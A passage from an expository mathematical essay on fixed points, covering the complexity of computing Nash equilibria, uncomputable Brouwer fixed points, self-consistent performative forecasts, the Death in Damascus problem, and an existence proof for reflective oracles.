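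The square root appears because the game has three players. In a two-player game, whether Row is indifferent depends only on Column's probabilities, so the equations are linear. With three players, it depends on products of the other two players' probabilities, so the equations are nonlinear. Nash expected that much more complex games might require "approximate computational methods". Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou allowed a small error because an exact equilibrium can require irrational numbers.

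Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class *FIXP* in 2007 to classify the problem of finding an exact equilibrium. A problem is in FIXP if it can be translated into finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's map $T$ is such a function, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that it is FIXP-complete for three or more players. If the functions may multiply only by constants, and so are piecewise linear, the resulting class is PPAD.

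The probabilities in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium may be far from those of any exact equilibrium. If one action always gives a player a payoff 0.001 higher than another, always choosing the worse action is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, but the only exact equilibrium gives that action probability zero. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that getting close to an exact equilibrium with three players is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is below a given whole number. The sum and the whole number may agree to a very large number of digits, and nobody knows whether the problem is even in NP.

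### How small an error is feasible

In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a method for computing an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with a fixed $\varepsilon$, say 0.01, when two players have $n$ actions each and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose we draw about $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ actions at random from each player's strategy in an exact equilibrium, and each player then chooses uniformly among their own draws. With enough draws, the average payoff of every action changes so little that the result is likely to be an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. So an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of this form exists, and we can find one without knowing the exact equilibrium by trying all possible draws. This takes $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$ steps, which for a fixed $\varepsilon$ is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly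 than an exponential.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that this is close to the best possible for some fixed $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes the *exponential time hypothesis for PPAD*, which is that End of Line takes time close to $2^n$, where $n$ is now the size of the circuits. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used GPT-5.6 to prove a similar result for errors that shrink as the game grows, so the $\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent also seems unavoidable. This proof also assumes a conjecture from *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), roughly that the problem stays hard in many-player games even if a small fraction of the players may be far from a best reply.

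Rubinstein's $\varepsilon$ is very small, so polynomial-time algorithms may still achieve larger errors. An algorithm by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou achieves an error of $1/2$ in three steps. It picks any action $x$ for Row, then Column's best reply $y$ to $x$, then Row's best reply $x'$ to $y$. Row plays $x$ and $x'$ with probability $1/2$ each, and Column plays $y$. Compared with a best reply, Row can lose at most 1, and only when Row plays $x$. Column can also lose at most 1, and only when Row plays $x'$, because $y$ is a best reply to $x$. In the uneven game, with Row's payoffs divided by 3 to fit the range, starting from heads gives $p = 1/2$ and $q = 0$. Row could then gain $1/6$ by switching to tails, and Column could gain nothing.

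By 2008 the guaranteed error was down to 0.3393. Fifteen years later, a refinement brought it to $1/3$ (plus an arbitrarily small amount, as in the later results below). *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) reports about 0.30954. Li and Li developed the algorithm and proof using OpenAI's Codex, after corresponding with a researcher whose preprint claimed to beat $1/3$ by $7.5 \times 10^{-45}$. For symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and interchangeable payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reports $1 - 1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.293. These are recent preprints, and they leave a wide gap between the errors achievable in polynomial time and the tiny error that Rubinstein's result rules out.

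More is known about games with many players. If each player has two actions and chooses by tossing a fair coin, the error is at most $1/2$, because each player then earns the average of the two actions' payoffs. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, who introduced the Pure-Circuit problem in 2022, proved that achieving any smaller fixed error is PPAD-hard when each player's payoff depends on only a few others.

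With more actions and a fixed number of players, the known guarantees on error get worse as the number of players grows, approaching 1, which every strategy profile achieves trivially. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*. They turn any game into a larger one in which the average payoff is always close to 0. Every player of the larger game could get a payoff close to 1 by switching strategies, unless the players' current strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game. If the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD holds, it follows that no fixed error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every number of players.

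In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that an AI model had disproved the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, which concerns logical formulas. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis and a prominent sceptic of it are helping to organise an independent review. Deng and colleagues note that even if the claims are correct, they don't directly contradict the version for PPAD, which already allows for speedups as small as those reported.

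### Hard and uncomputable

Finding an equilibrium can be very hard, but when the payoffs are rational numbers, an algorithm can always do it, however many players there are. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities, and a procedure by the logician Alfred Tarski solves any such system that has a solution. It can compute the equilibrium probabilities to any number of digits.

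If payoffs can be any real numbers, however, no single algorithm can compute an equilibrium for every game, because it can read the payoffs only as ever better approximations. This is true even for games with one player and two actions. Suppose the first action has payoff 0 and the second has payoff $d$. In equilibrium, the player chooses the second action with certainty if $d > 0$, the first with certainty if $d < 0$, and either action with any probability if $d = 0$. Suppose an algorithm could always compute the second action's probability in some equilibrium to within $1/4$. When $d = 0$, it must answer after reading finitely many approximations, which are also consistent with some positive $d$ and some negative one. It would therefore give the same answer for all three values. An answer below $3/4$ is wrong for the positive $d$, and any other answer is wrong for the negative one.

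Each such game still has an equilibrium with computable probabilities if its payoffs are *computable*, meaning that a program can print them to any accuracy. This is because the computable numbers satisfy the algebraic laws that Tarski's procedure relies on. In the one-player example, one of two trivial programs is correct, but no general method can determine which.

The problem can be more severe with Brouwer's theorem, because some computable maps of the square to itself have no computable fixed point. V. P. Orevkov constructed one in 1963 and Günter Baigger another in 1985. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (2008) explains that they used different definitions of a computable map. Orevkov's requires the map to have values only at computable points, while Baigger's requires it to be continuous on the whole square, with a computable bound on how quickly its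 values can change.

The idea is easiest to see for a map defined only on computable points. Run all programs in parallel, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. When program $e$ first prints a number with a stated error below $2^{-e-2}$, center an open interval of length $2^{-e-1}$ on that number. Every computable number between 0 and 1 lies in some interval, because some program computes it. But the lengths add up to at most $1/2$, so the intervals miss many numbers between 0 and 1, all of them uncomputable.

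We call a point of the square covered if both its coordinates lie in these intervals. At any stage, only finitely many intervals have appeared, and the covered points form separate rectangles. On each rectangle, we can define a continuous map $r$ that sends every point to the edge of the square and leaves points on the edge in place. When a new interval merges some rectangles, we can extend $r$ to the larger rectangle without changing its earlier values, because rectangles have no holes. To compute $r$ at a computable point, a program waits until a rectangle contains the point.

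The last step is to apply $r$ and then rotate the square by half a turn. The combined map sends every computable point to the edge, so a computable fixed point would have to be on the edge. But $r$ leaves points on the edge in place, and the half-turn then moves them to the opposite side, so the map has no computable fixed point. It can't extend continuously to the whole square, because the extension would have no fixed point at all, contradicting Brouwer's theorem. Baigger's map does have fixed points, but each has at least one uncomputable coordinate.

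*Connected Choice and the Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem* (2012) notes that a computable map on an interval always has a computable fixed point, which is not true in higher dimensions. Approximate fixed points are computable in any finite dimension, since a search through fine enough subdivisions finds a point that the map moves by less than any chosen amount. But we have no general way to tell how close that point is to a true fixed point. Reflective oracles, whose existence also follows from a fixed-point theorem, are uncomputable too, although some are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's guesses converge to their answers without a known error bound.

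### What hardness means for theories that assume equilibrium

Economists and others often predict behaviour by assuming that people or firms are in equilibrium. The computer scientist Kamal Jain objected that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either. The objection doesn't depend on how people reason. If bargaining, evolution or trial and error led to an equilibrium quickly in every game, and a computer could simulate the process efficiently, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem. Aaronson claims, more modestly, that anyone who considers the existence of equilibria relevant to debates about free markets should also consider the hardness of finding them relevant.

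A common reply is that equilibrium describes an ideal. It specifies the profiles in which no player has a reason to change strategy, not how players reach one. On this view, the hardness of finding an equilibrium is not an objection to the concept, just as the difficulty of proving theorems is not an objection to the ideal of believing all the consequences of one's beliefs. PPAD-completeness is also a worst-case result. The games in the hardness proofs simulate circuits, while many games of economic interest have special structure that can make them easier to solve. For instance, linear programming solves two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time.

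The reply seems right about equilibrium as a standard for judging strategies, but it doesn't support predicting that players will meet that standard in large, arbitrary games. Such a prediction needs some reason to think the players can reach an equilibrium, such as special structure in the game, a tolerance for error or outside help. Outside help can be effective because checking a proposed profile against each player's pure strategies is much easier than finding an equilibrium, though whoever proposes the profile still has to find it.

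## Why predicting a predictor calls for a fixed point

Players can't always reach an equilibrium by predicting each other exactly. In Matching Pennies, two programs can't both predict the other's move and play the best reply to it, however much computing power they have. This is true even if each has a copy of the other's source code, which gives it more information than a person, who can only guess what an opponent will do.

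### Two programs with each other's source code

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider two deterministic programs, Row and Column, that play Matching Pennies with access to each other's code. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, lets us write such a pair. Suppose both programs predict correctly and act on their predictions. Row plays the face it predicts for Column, so the coins match. Column plays the opposite of the face it predicts for Row, so the coins differ. The coins can't both match and differ, so at least one program must predict wrongly, ignore its prediction or never finish.

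If the programs predict by simulation, neither ever lays down a coin, because Row runs Column's code, which runs Row's code, which runs Column's code again, without end. The economist Ken Binmore described this problem in 1987, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He wrote that a universal machine can simulate any opponent, but it can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

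The endless loop and the contradiction are separate problems. If both programs earned a point for matching, "both play heads" would be a consistent pair of predictions, but programs that simulate each other would still loop. In Matching Pennies, no method can find a consistent pair of deterministic predictions, because none exists.

More computing power doesn't help either. Suppose Row has a *halting oracle*, an outside source of answers to every question of the form "does this ordinary program ever stop?". Row can then predict an ordinary Column without simulating it, by asking about a modified copy of Column that stops only if Column plays heads. But Row is no longer an ordinary program, so Column can't predict Row. If Column gets the oracle too, Row's question is about a program that uses the oracle, and the oracle only covers programs that don't. A stronger oracle could cover those programs,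 but not programs that use the stronger oracle itself.

A *diagonal argument* shows why no deterministic oracle can close this gap. A program can ask the oracle to predict the program's own output, 0 or 1, and then return the opposite. The oracle's prediction for this program is always wrong, so no such oracle can correctly predict every program that consults it. The same problem arises between the two players of Matching Pennies. Row copies its prediction of Column and Column reverses its prediction of Row, so both predictions can't be correct.

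We can write the contradiction as an equation. If the oracle's answer is $x$, the program returns $1-x$, so a correct answer needs

$$x = 1-x.$$

The equation $x = 1 - x$ has no solution if $x$ must be 0 or 1, but $x = 1/2$ solves it if $x$ may be a probability. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, the program returns 1 with probability $1-x$, so at $x = 1/2$ the oracle's answers have the same distribution as the program's outputs. Each answer the program receives is still wrong, because the program reverses it, but the probability is now correct.

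In the uneven game, suppose each program forecasts the probability that the other plays heads. If both reply optimally to their forecasts, both forecasts can be correct only at the equilibrium, so Row must forecast $1/4$ and Column must forecast $1/2$. But both programs are then indifferent between heads and tails, so optimal play doesn't explain why each would play heads with exactly the probability the other forecasts. Reflective oracles, which randomise in borderline cases, supply these probabilities.

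### Forecasts that stay true when published

Economists faced a version of this problem before computer programs existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with von Neumann, argued that economic forecasts can't be reliable, because people act on a published forecast and so change the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses traffic as an example. If a service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

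Two papers answered Morgenstern in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which a published poll may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the one behind. Their question was whether a forecast can be correct after everyone has reacted to it. Let $f(p)$ be the probability of an event if the forecaster announces $p$. The forecast is *self-consistent* if

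$$f(p) = p.$$

If $f$ is continuous, Brouwer's theorem for an interval guarantees at least one such $p$.

For example, let $p$ be the announced probability of a traffic jam, and suppose the jam then occurs with probability $f(p) = 0.7 - 0.4p$. The jam has probability 0.7 if drivers hear a forecast of 0, and a higher forecast keeps more of them away. A forecast of 0.7 would reduce the probability to 0.42, so it would be wrong. The self-consistent forecast solves $p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, which gives $p = 0.5$.

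The forecaster could also reach the self-consistent forecast by publishing one correction after another. Starting from 0.7, the corrections are 0.42, 0.532, 0.487 and so on. Each error is 0.4 times the size of the previous one and on the other side of 0.5. But a self-consistent forecast can exist even if the corrections don't converge. If drivers reacted more strongly, with $f(p) = 1-p$, the corrections would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, although 0.5 would still be self-consistent.

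A similar result holds in machine learning, where companies often retrain a predictive model on data that the previous version influenced. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that this process converges to a single stable model if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data respond weakly enough to the model. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the error then shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each round, as it does with the factor 0.4 above.

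To solve the equation in advance, the forecaster has to know $f$. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, argues that this is difficult because $f$ depends on how many people will believe the forecast and how they will react. Continuity can also fail in the economic models themselves. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

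### More than one correct forecast

The equation can have several solutions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors also read the answer. If the answer is 0.1, the probability of success becomes 0.1. The same is true of 0.8 and 0.9, though 0.8 is an unstable solution. All three forecasts are correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to publish, and the choice affects whether the company survives. Heitzig therefore proposes reporting a set of probabilities rather than one.

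Rewarding the forecaster for accuracy can settle that choice in favor of the more predictable outcome, whatever the founder would prefer. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A correct forecast $p$ then has an average penalty of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8 and 0.09 for 0.1 or 0.9.

A forecaster who knows $f$ may even gain by publishing a forecast that isn't self-consistent. If $f(p) = 0.9 - 0.5p$, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, but the average penalty is

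$$(f(p)-p)^2 + f(p)\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr) = 0.9 - 2.3p + 2p^2,$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.575$. The true probability is then 0.6125. The forecaster accepts a small error in return for an event that is slightly easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it produces, and *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better on the data which that other model would produce. Here 0.6 is stable and 0.575 is optimal.

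*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to hold the probability $f(p)$ fixed while choosing the best forecast for it, then repeat with the new forecast. The forecaster then no longer gains from influencing the event. If the procedure converges, it reaches a self-consistent forecast, but which one can depend on the starting forecast. In the startup example, it can end at 0.1 or 0.9.

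### Objections to Simon's proof

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert criticised Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem for treating discrete quantities as continuous and for assuming that mathematics alone can establish facts about society. He also considered the proof redundant, because experience already shows that published election forecasts can come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) made a related criticism, that the real burden of the proof is "protosociological", not mathematical. Simon replied that year and returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The cosmologist John Barrow later objected in a letter, *In short* (1998), that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

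The objection about discreteness is mathematically correct but often makes little practical difference. In an electorate of $N$ people, a candidate can receive only $N+1$ possible vote counts, so the vote share can't vary continuously with the forecast. Suppose each voter switches sides when the forecast passes some threshold, and no two voters have the same threshold. The share then changes in steps of $1/N$. Its graph can't jump across the diagonal by more than one step, so some forecast is right to within $1/N$. With a million voters, the error is at most 0.0001 percentage points.

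The objection is much more serious if many voters share a threshold, and 50% is an obvious one in an election. If everyone votes for whichever candidate is behind in the forecast, the entire electorate switches at that point, and no forecast is close to correct.

Aubert was also right that the theorem can't show that voters react continuously. But Morgenstern had claimed that a forecast's influence on its subject *necessarily* makes the forecast wrong, and one continuous reaction with a self-consistent forecast is enough to refute this. I don't think the proof is redundant either, since a forecast can come true in an election where few voters paid attention to it, whereas the theorem covers cases in which everyone reacts.

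### A reaction that jumps

Now suppose that an event happens exactly when its announced probability is below $1/2$:

$$f(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p<\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{if } p\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Any forecast below $1/2$ makes the event certain and any other forecast makes it impossible, so no forecast is right. The graph of $f$ jumps over the diagonal. Changing $f$ so that the event happens when the forecast is exactly $1/2$ doesn't help, because $f(1/2)$ would then be 1.

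Allowing every value from 0 to 1 at $p = 1/2$ fills in the jump and gives a fixed point there. The result is the set-valued map $\Phi$ from the derivation of Kakutani's theorem, where it described Row's replies to Column's replies. Brouwer's theorem is therefore enough when the event reacts continuously to the forecast, but we need Kakutani's when the agents' best replies jump.

Filling in the jump changes the situation being modelled, because a forecast of $1/2$ is correct only if the event then happens with probability $1/2$. Something in the world therefore has to randomise at that forecast. A player in a game can do this, because they are indifferent at the threshold and lose nothing by mixing. A thermostat that switches on exactly when the forecast is below $1/2$ cannot, because it always stays off at $1/2$.

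The forecaster can randomise even when the forecast determines whether the event happens. Suppose that the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51, and that the event always happens after a forecast of 0.49 and never after 0.51. The event then happens half the time, which matches the average forecast of $1/2$. The forecasts pass a test of overall accuracy, but checking the days with a forecast of 0.49 separately would show that the event happened on all of them.

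Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, makes this precise. Let $y$ be the outcome and $c(p)$ a test that gives different weights to different forecasts. A randomised forecast passes the test if the average of $c(p)(y-p)$ is close to zero. In the example, that average is

$$0.255\,\bigl(c(0.49)-c(0.51)\bigr),$$

which is small for any test whose weights change only gradually with the forecast. A test that counts only forecasts below $1/2$ fails it. For many classes of tests, Perdomo proves, efficient algorithms find randomised forecasts that pass all of them to within a small error, with no continuity assumption about how people react. The algorithms learn from observed outcomes, so they don't need to know $f$ either. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had proved only that a correct forecast exists.

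Passing the tests doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose people make every forecast come true, so that $f(p) = p$. Then 0, $1/2$ and 1 are all correct forecasts, but 0 and 1 predict the outcome perfectly, while $1/2$ predicts it no better than a coin toss. Perdomo shows that a forecast can pass every bounded test and still have the largest expected squared error of any available forecast.

### A sentence about its own probability

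Logic has a similar problem with truth. The sentence "this sentence is false" can be neither true nor false without contradiction. The logician Alfred Tarski used this idea to prove that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses his theorem to show that certain probabilities over arithmetic sentences can't be defined within arithmetic.

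In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced truth with probability, using a language with a symbol $P$ for the probabilities of its own sentences. They required that if $P(\varphi)$ lies strictly between two fractions $a$ and $b$, the statement "$a < P(\varphi) < b$" has probability 1. This makes the values of $P$ certain, under $P$ itself, to any desired precision, though not exactly.

An example shows why exactness must be dropped. Let $G$ be the sentence "$P(G) < 1/2$". This is the jumping event again, since $G$ is true exactly when its probability is below $1/2$. If $P(G)$ were below $1/2$, that fact would have probability 1, but that fact is $G$, which is a contradiction. If $P(G)$ were above $1/2$, that fact would have probability 1 and $G$ would have probability 0, another contradiction. So $P(G) = 1/2$, which makes $G$ false even though it has probability $1/2$. If $P$ gave probability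 1 to its exact values, $G$ would have to have probability 0.

The proof that a suitable $P$ exists uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. The inexactness at the boundary plays the same role as the segment that fills in the jump, and it limits what else we can require of $P$. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a few laws of probability and adds the principle that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. The sentence "This sentence does not have probability 1" then leads to a contradiction.

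### Death in Damascus

An agent can face the same problem alone if its situation depends on a prediction of its own choice. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in 1978, based on an old story. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or travel to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be and will be waiting there. Suppose he values escape at 10 and the journey at −1.

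*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by the expected value of what they cause. The man's journey doesn't cause Death to move, so he should treat Death's location as settled, if unknown. Let $x$ be the probability he gives to his own going to Aleppo. Since he trusts Death's prediction, $x$ is also the probability that Death is in Aleppo. The two options are worth

$$\text{stay: } 10x, \qquad \text{go: } 10(1-x)-1 = 9-10x.$$

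If the man is sure that he will stay, his probability of going is $x = 0$, and going looks better by 9. If he is sure that he will go, then $x = 1$ and staying looks better by 11. Either way, he has a reason to change his mind. The options are equally good when $20x = 9$, so the only stable probability of going is $x = 0.45$. If Death is right only 99% of the time, whichever city the man chooses, the stable probability falls slightly, to about 0.449.

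The man's belief about what he will do corresponds to the public forecast, and his best option corresponds to the reaction. He should go if the probability in his belief is below 0.45 and stay if it is above, and at 0.45 any mixture of the two is optimal. Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point for any finite number of options, as long as their expected values vary continuously with the probabilities the agent assigns to its own actions.

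This is not quite a Nash equilibrium between the man and Death. If Death were a player who got 1 for meeting the man and 0 otherwise, the man would have to go to Aleppo with probability $1/2$ to keep Death indifferent, and Death would have to go there with probability 0.45 to keep the man indifferent. In the original problem Death has no payoffs and just matches the man's probability, so both probabilities are 0.45.

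Philosophers call an option *ratifiable* if it still looks best to an agent who supposes that they have chosen it. James Joyce and Gibbard used this idea in 1998 to justify mixed equilibria within causal decision theory. As Fallenstein and colleagues describe it, the agent updates on the evidence that they take an action, then asks whether that action has the best expected consequences. For the man in Damascus, staying and going both fail this test, but going with probability 0.45 passes, provided that Death can predict the probability but not the result of the randomisation.

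In 1990, Brian Skyrms modelled how an agent's thinking changes over time. The man starts with some probability of going, works out which option is better, shifts some probability towards it and repeats. A *deliberational equilibrium* is a point where this process stops changing his probabilities. Nash's map $T$ is one of the rules Skyrms considered for the shift. If we divide the payoffs by 10 to keep the steps small, $T$ takes the man's probability from 0.5 to 0.476, 0.465 and 0.458, and on towards 0.45. With the original payoffs, the steps overshoot and the probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.33, 0.74 and 0.14. Smaller steps are enough to make the process converge here, unlike in the uneven game, because Death's probability follows the man's immediately.

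Although 0.45 is stable, it isn't the best probability for the man to have. If Death matches the man's probability but randomises separately, going with probability $x$ is worth

$$10\cdot 2x(1-x) - x = 19x-20x^2$$

on average. This is 4.5 at $x = 0.45$ but slightly more, 4.5125, at $x = 0.475$. The man can't settle on 0.475 by causal reasoning, because staying looks better there. The gap is the same as the one between a stable and an optimal forecast.

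A more basic objection is that the man must either stay or go, and a probability of 0.45 doesn't tell him which. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) distinguishes two responses. In Skyrms's model, staying and going are the only options, so the man is undecided if his deliberation ends at 0.45, and some philosophers don't regard this as a flaw in the theory. Joyce, and Frank Arntzenius in a 2008 paper, instead prescribe the mixture, which the man can carry out if he has a chance device.

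Even then, he has to act on the device's result. Suppose the result is that he should go. If Death knew only the probability, going and staying are still worth 4.5 each, so he has no reason either to follow the result or to ignore it. If Death also foresaw the result, it is evidence that Death is in Aleppo, so the man would rather stay, but Death will have foreseen that too. If Death always predicts the final act, the man never escapes, and going with probability 0.45 is worth $-0.45$ on average, while staying for certain is worth 0.

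*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) uses this case against causal decision theory. In its version, the man settles on staying with probability 50.05%, as the equation gives if the journey costs a thousandth of what escaping is worth. He never believes that he can escape, yet he compares his options by imagining that Death's location is independent of his choice. The objection seems right if Death foresees the final act, since the man then pays for a journey that he knows won't save him. It is much weaker if Death can predict only the probability, because Death's location is then independent of the device's output.

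## Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can query the same oracle. No deterministic oracle can do this, because a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. They show that agents who act on the oracle's answers play a Nash equilibrium, with the oracle supplying the randomness.

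### What the oracle answers

The programs here are *oracle machines*, which are ordinary programs that can also toss a coin with any chosen rational probability of heads and put questions to an oracle $O$. A question is a pair $(M,p)$, where $M$ is one of these programs and $p$ is a rational number between 0 and 1. It means, roughly, "Does $M$ return 1 with probability above $p$?", and the oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. Since $M$ may call the oracle too, we write $M^O$ for $M$ running with $O$.

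Consider first the programs that halt with probability 1 and return 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such $M$ and every $p$,

$$\Pr(M^O=1)>p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p)=1)=1,$$
$$\Pr(M^O=1)<p \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(O(M,p)=1)=0.$$

If $M$ returns 1 with probability exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. Calls are independent, even when a program repeats a question. The probability of the answer 1 for each question therefore describes an oracle completely.

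The liar program from the diagonal argument asks about itself and returns the opposite of the answer:

$$M^O = 1-O(M,\tfrac12).$$

Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so the liar returns 1 with probability $1-x$. A definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle must randomise. It may do so only if $1-x=1/2$, which gives $x=1/2$. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must give each answer to this question with equal probability.

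The oracle still gives accurate information about the liar. It always answers yes when asked whether the liar returns 1 with probability above 0.49, and always answers no when asked the same about 0.51. A program can find any other program's probability of returning 1 to any precision by asking about one threshold after another. But it can't find out for certain that the probability is exactly $1/2$, because a random answer looks the same as a definite one.

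A liar program could also ask the same question many times, estimate $x$ from the answers, and return the opposite of what the estimate suggests. This still doesn't produce a contradiction, because with a fixed number of calls, the probability that the program returns 1 is a polynomial in $x$, so it varies continuously and can't skip the threshold. For example, let $D$ ask the question $(D,1/2)$ twice and return 1 only if both answers are 0. By the same argument as before, the probability that it returns 1, which is $(1-x)^2$, must equal $1/2$, so $x = 1-1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.29. The oracle may therefore need irrational probabilities, even though the programs can toss only coins with rational probabilities.

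### Why a reflective oracle exists

Each of these examples involves one question, but a reflective oracle has to satisfy the conditions for all programs at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other in long chains or loops. The existence proof treats the behaviour of the oracle and of all programs as a single point in an infinite-dimensional set, and shows that at least one such point is self-consistent.

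A point consists of two functions:

- $\text{query}(M,p)$ is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question $(M,p)$.
- $\text{eval}(M)$ is a proposed value for the probability that $M$ returns 1.

The proposed values are wrong for most points. Each function value is a number between 0 and 1, and there are countably many programs and questions, so the set of all points is a product of countably many intervals. This set is convex, and it is compact by *Tychonoff's theorem*, which states that a product of compact sets is compact. A sequence of points converges if each coordinate converges. With this notion of convergence, the surrounding space meets the conditions of Ky Fan's version of Kakutani's theorem.

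The proof also treats a program paused mid-run, together with the contents of its memory, as a program. One step of $M$ therefore leads to another program $N$, or to one of two programs $N_0$ and $N_1$ if the step is a coin toss or an oracle call.

Now let $\Phi$ assign to each point $(\text{query},\text{eval})$ the set of all points $(\text{query}',\text{eval}')$ that obey the following rules.

| Case | Rule |
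|---|---|
| $\text{eval}(M)>p$ | $\text{query}'(M,p)=1$ |
| $\text{eval}(M)<p$ | $\text{query}'(M,p)=0$ |
| $\text{eval}(M)=p$ | $\text{query}'(M,p)$ is any number from 0 to 1 |
| $M$ halts with output 0 or 1 | $\text{eval}'(M)$ is that output |
| $M$ halts with any other output | $\text{eval}'(M)$ is any number from 0 to 1 |
| $M$ takes an ordinary step to $N$ | $\text{eval}'(M)=\text{eval}(N)$ |
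| $M$ tosses a coin with probability $r$ of leading to $N_1$ | $\text{eval}'(M)=r\,\text{eval}(N_1)+(1-r)\,\text{eval}(N_0)$ |
| $M$ asks the question $(K,p)$, where $q=\text{query}(K,p)$ | $\text{eval}'(M)=q\,\text{eval}(N_1)+(1-q)\,\text{eval}(N_0)$ |

The rules look only one step ahead, so none of them requires running a program to the end.

The images are non-empty and convex because the rules restrict each coordinate separately, either to a single number or to the whole interval.

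To check that the graph is closed, take a convergent sequence of points and a convergent sequence of members of their images. Each rule for $\text{eval}'$ is an equation between continuous functions of a few coordinates, so it also holds in the limit. For $\text{query}'(M,p)$, suppose that $\text{eval}(M)>p$ at the limit. Then $\text{eval}(M)>p$ from some term of the sequence onwards, so $\text{query}'(M,p)$ equals 1 for those terms and in the limit. The case $\text{eval}(M)<p$ is the same with 0. If $\text{eval}(M)=p$ at the limit, any value is allowed, which keeps the graph closed just as the full segment at $q=1/4$ does in Row's best-reply graph.

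So $\Phi$ has a fixed point, where the rules hold with $\text{query}'=\text{query}$ and $\text{eval}'=\text{eval}$. Let the oracle answer with the probabilities in $\text{query}$. It remains to show that $\text{eval}(M)$ is the true probability that $M$ returns 1 when it runs with this oracle. We can prove by induction on $T$ that, for every program $M$,

$$\Pr(M^O\text{ returns 1 within }T\text{ steps})\;\le\;\text{eval}(M)\;\le\;1-\Pr(M^O\text{ returns 0 within }T\text{ steps}).$$

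For $T=0$ the claim is only that $\text{eval}(M)$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the claim holds for some $T$, and that the first step of $M$ is an oracle call. Then $\text{eval}(M)$ is the average of $\text{eval}(N_1)$ and $\text{eval}(N_0)$ with weights $q$ and $1-q$. The probability that $M$ returns 1 within $T+1$ steps is the same weighted average of the probabilities that $N_1$ and $N_0$ do so within $T$ steps. Both bounds therefore hold for $T+1$. This argument requires the calls to be independent, since otherwise the first answer could change the probabilities of later ones. The argument for the other kinds of step is similar.

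Letting $T$ grow without limit gives

$$\Pr(M^O=1)\;\le\;\text{eval}(M)\;\le\;1-\Pr(M^O=0).$$

If $M$ halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, the lower and upper bounds on $\text{eval}(M)$ are equal, so $\text{eval}(M)$ is the true probability. The first three rules are then the definition of a reflective oracle, which completes the proof.

### Programs that may not halt

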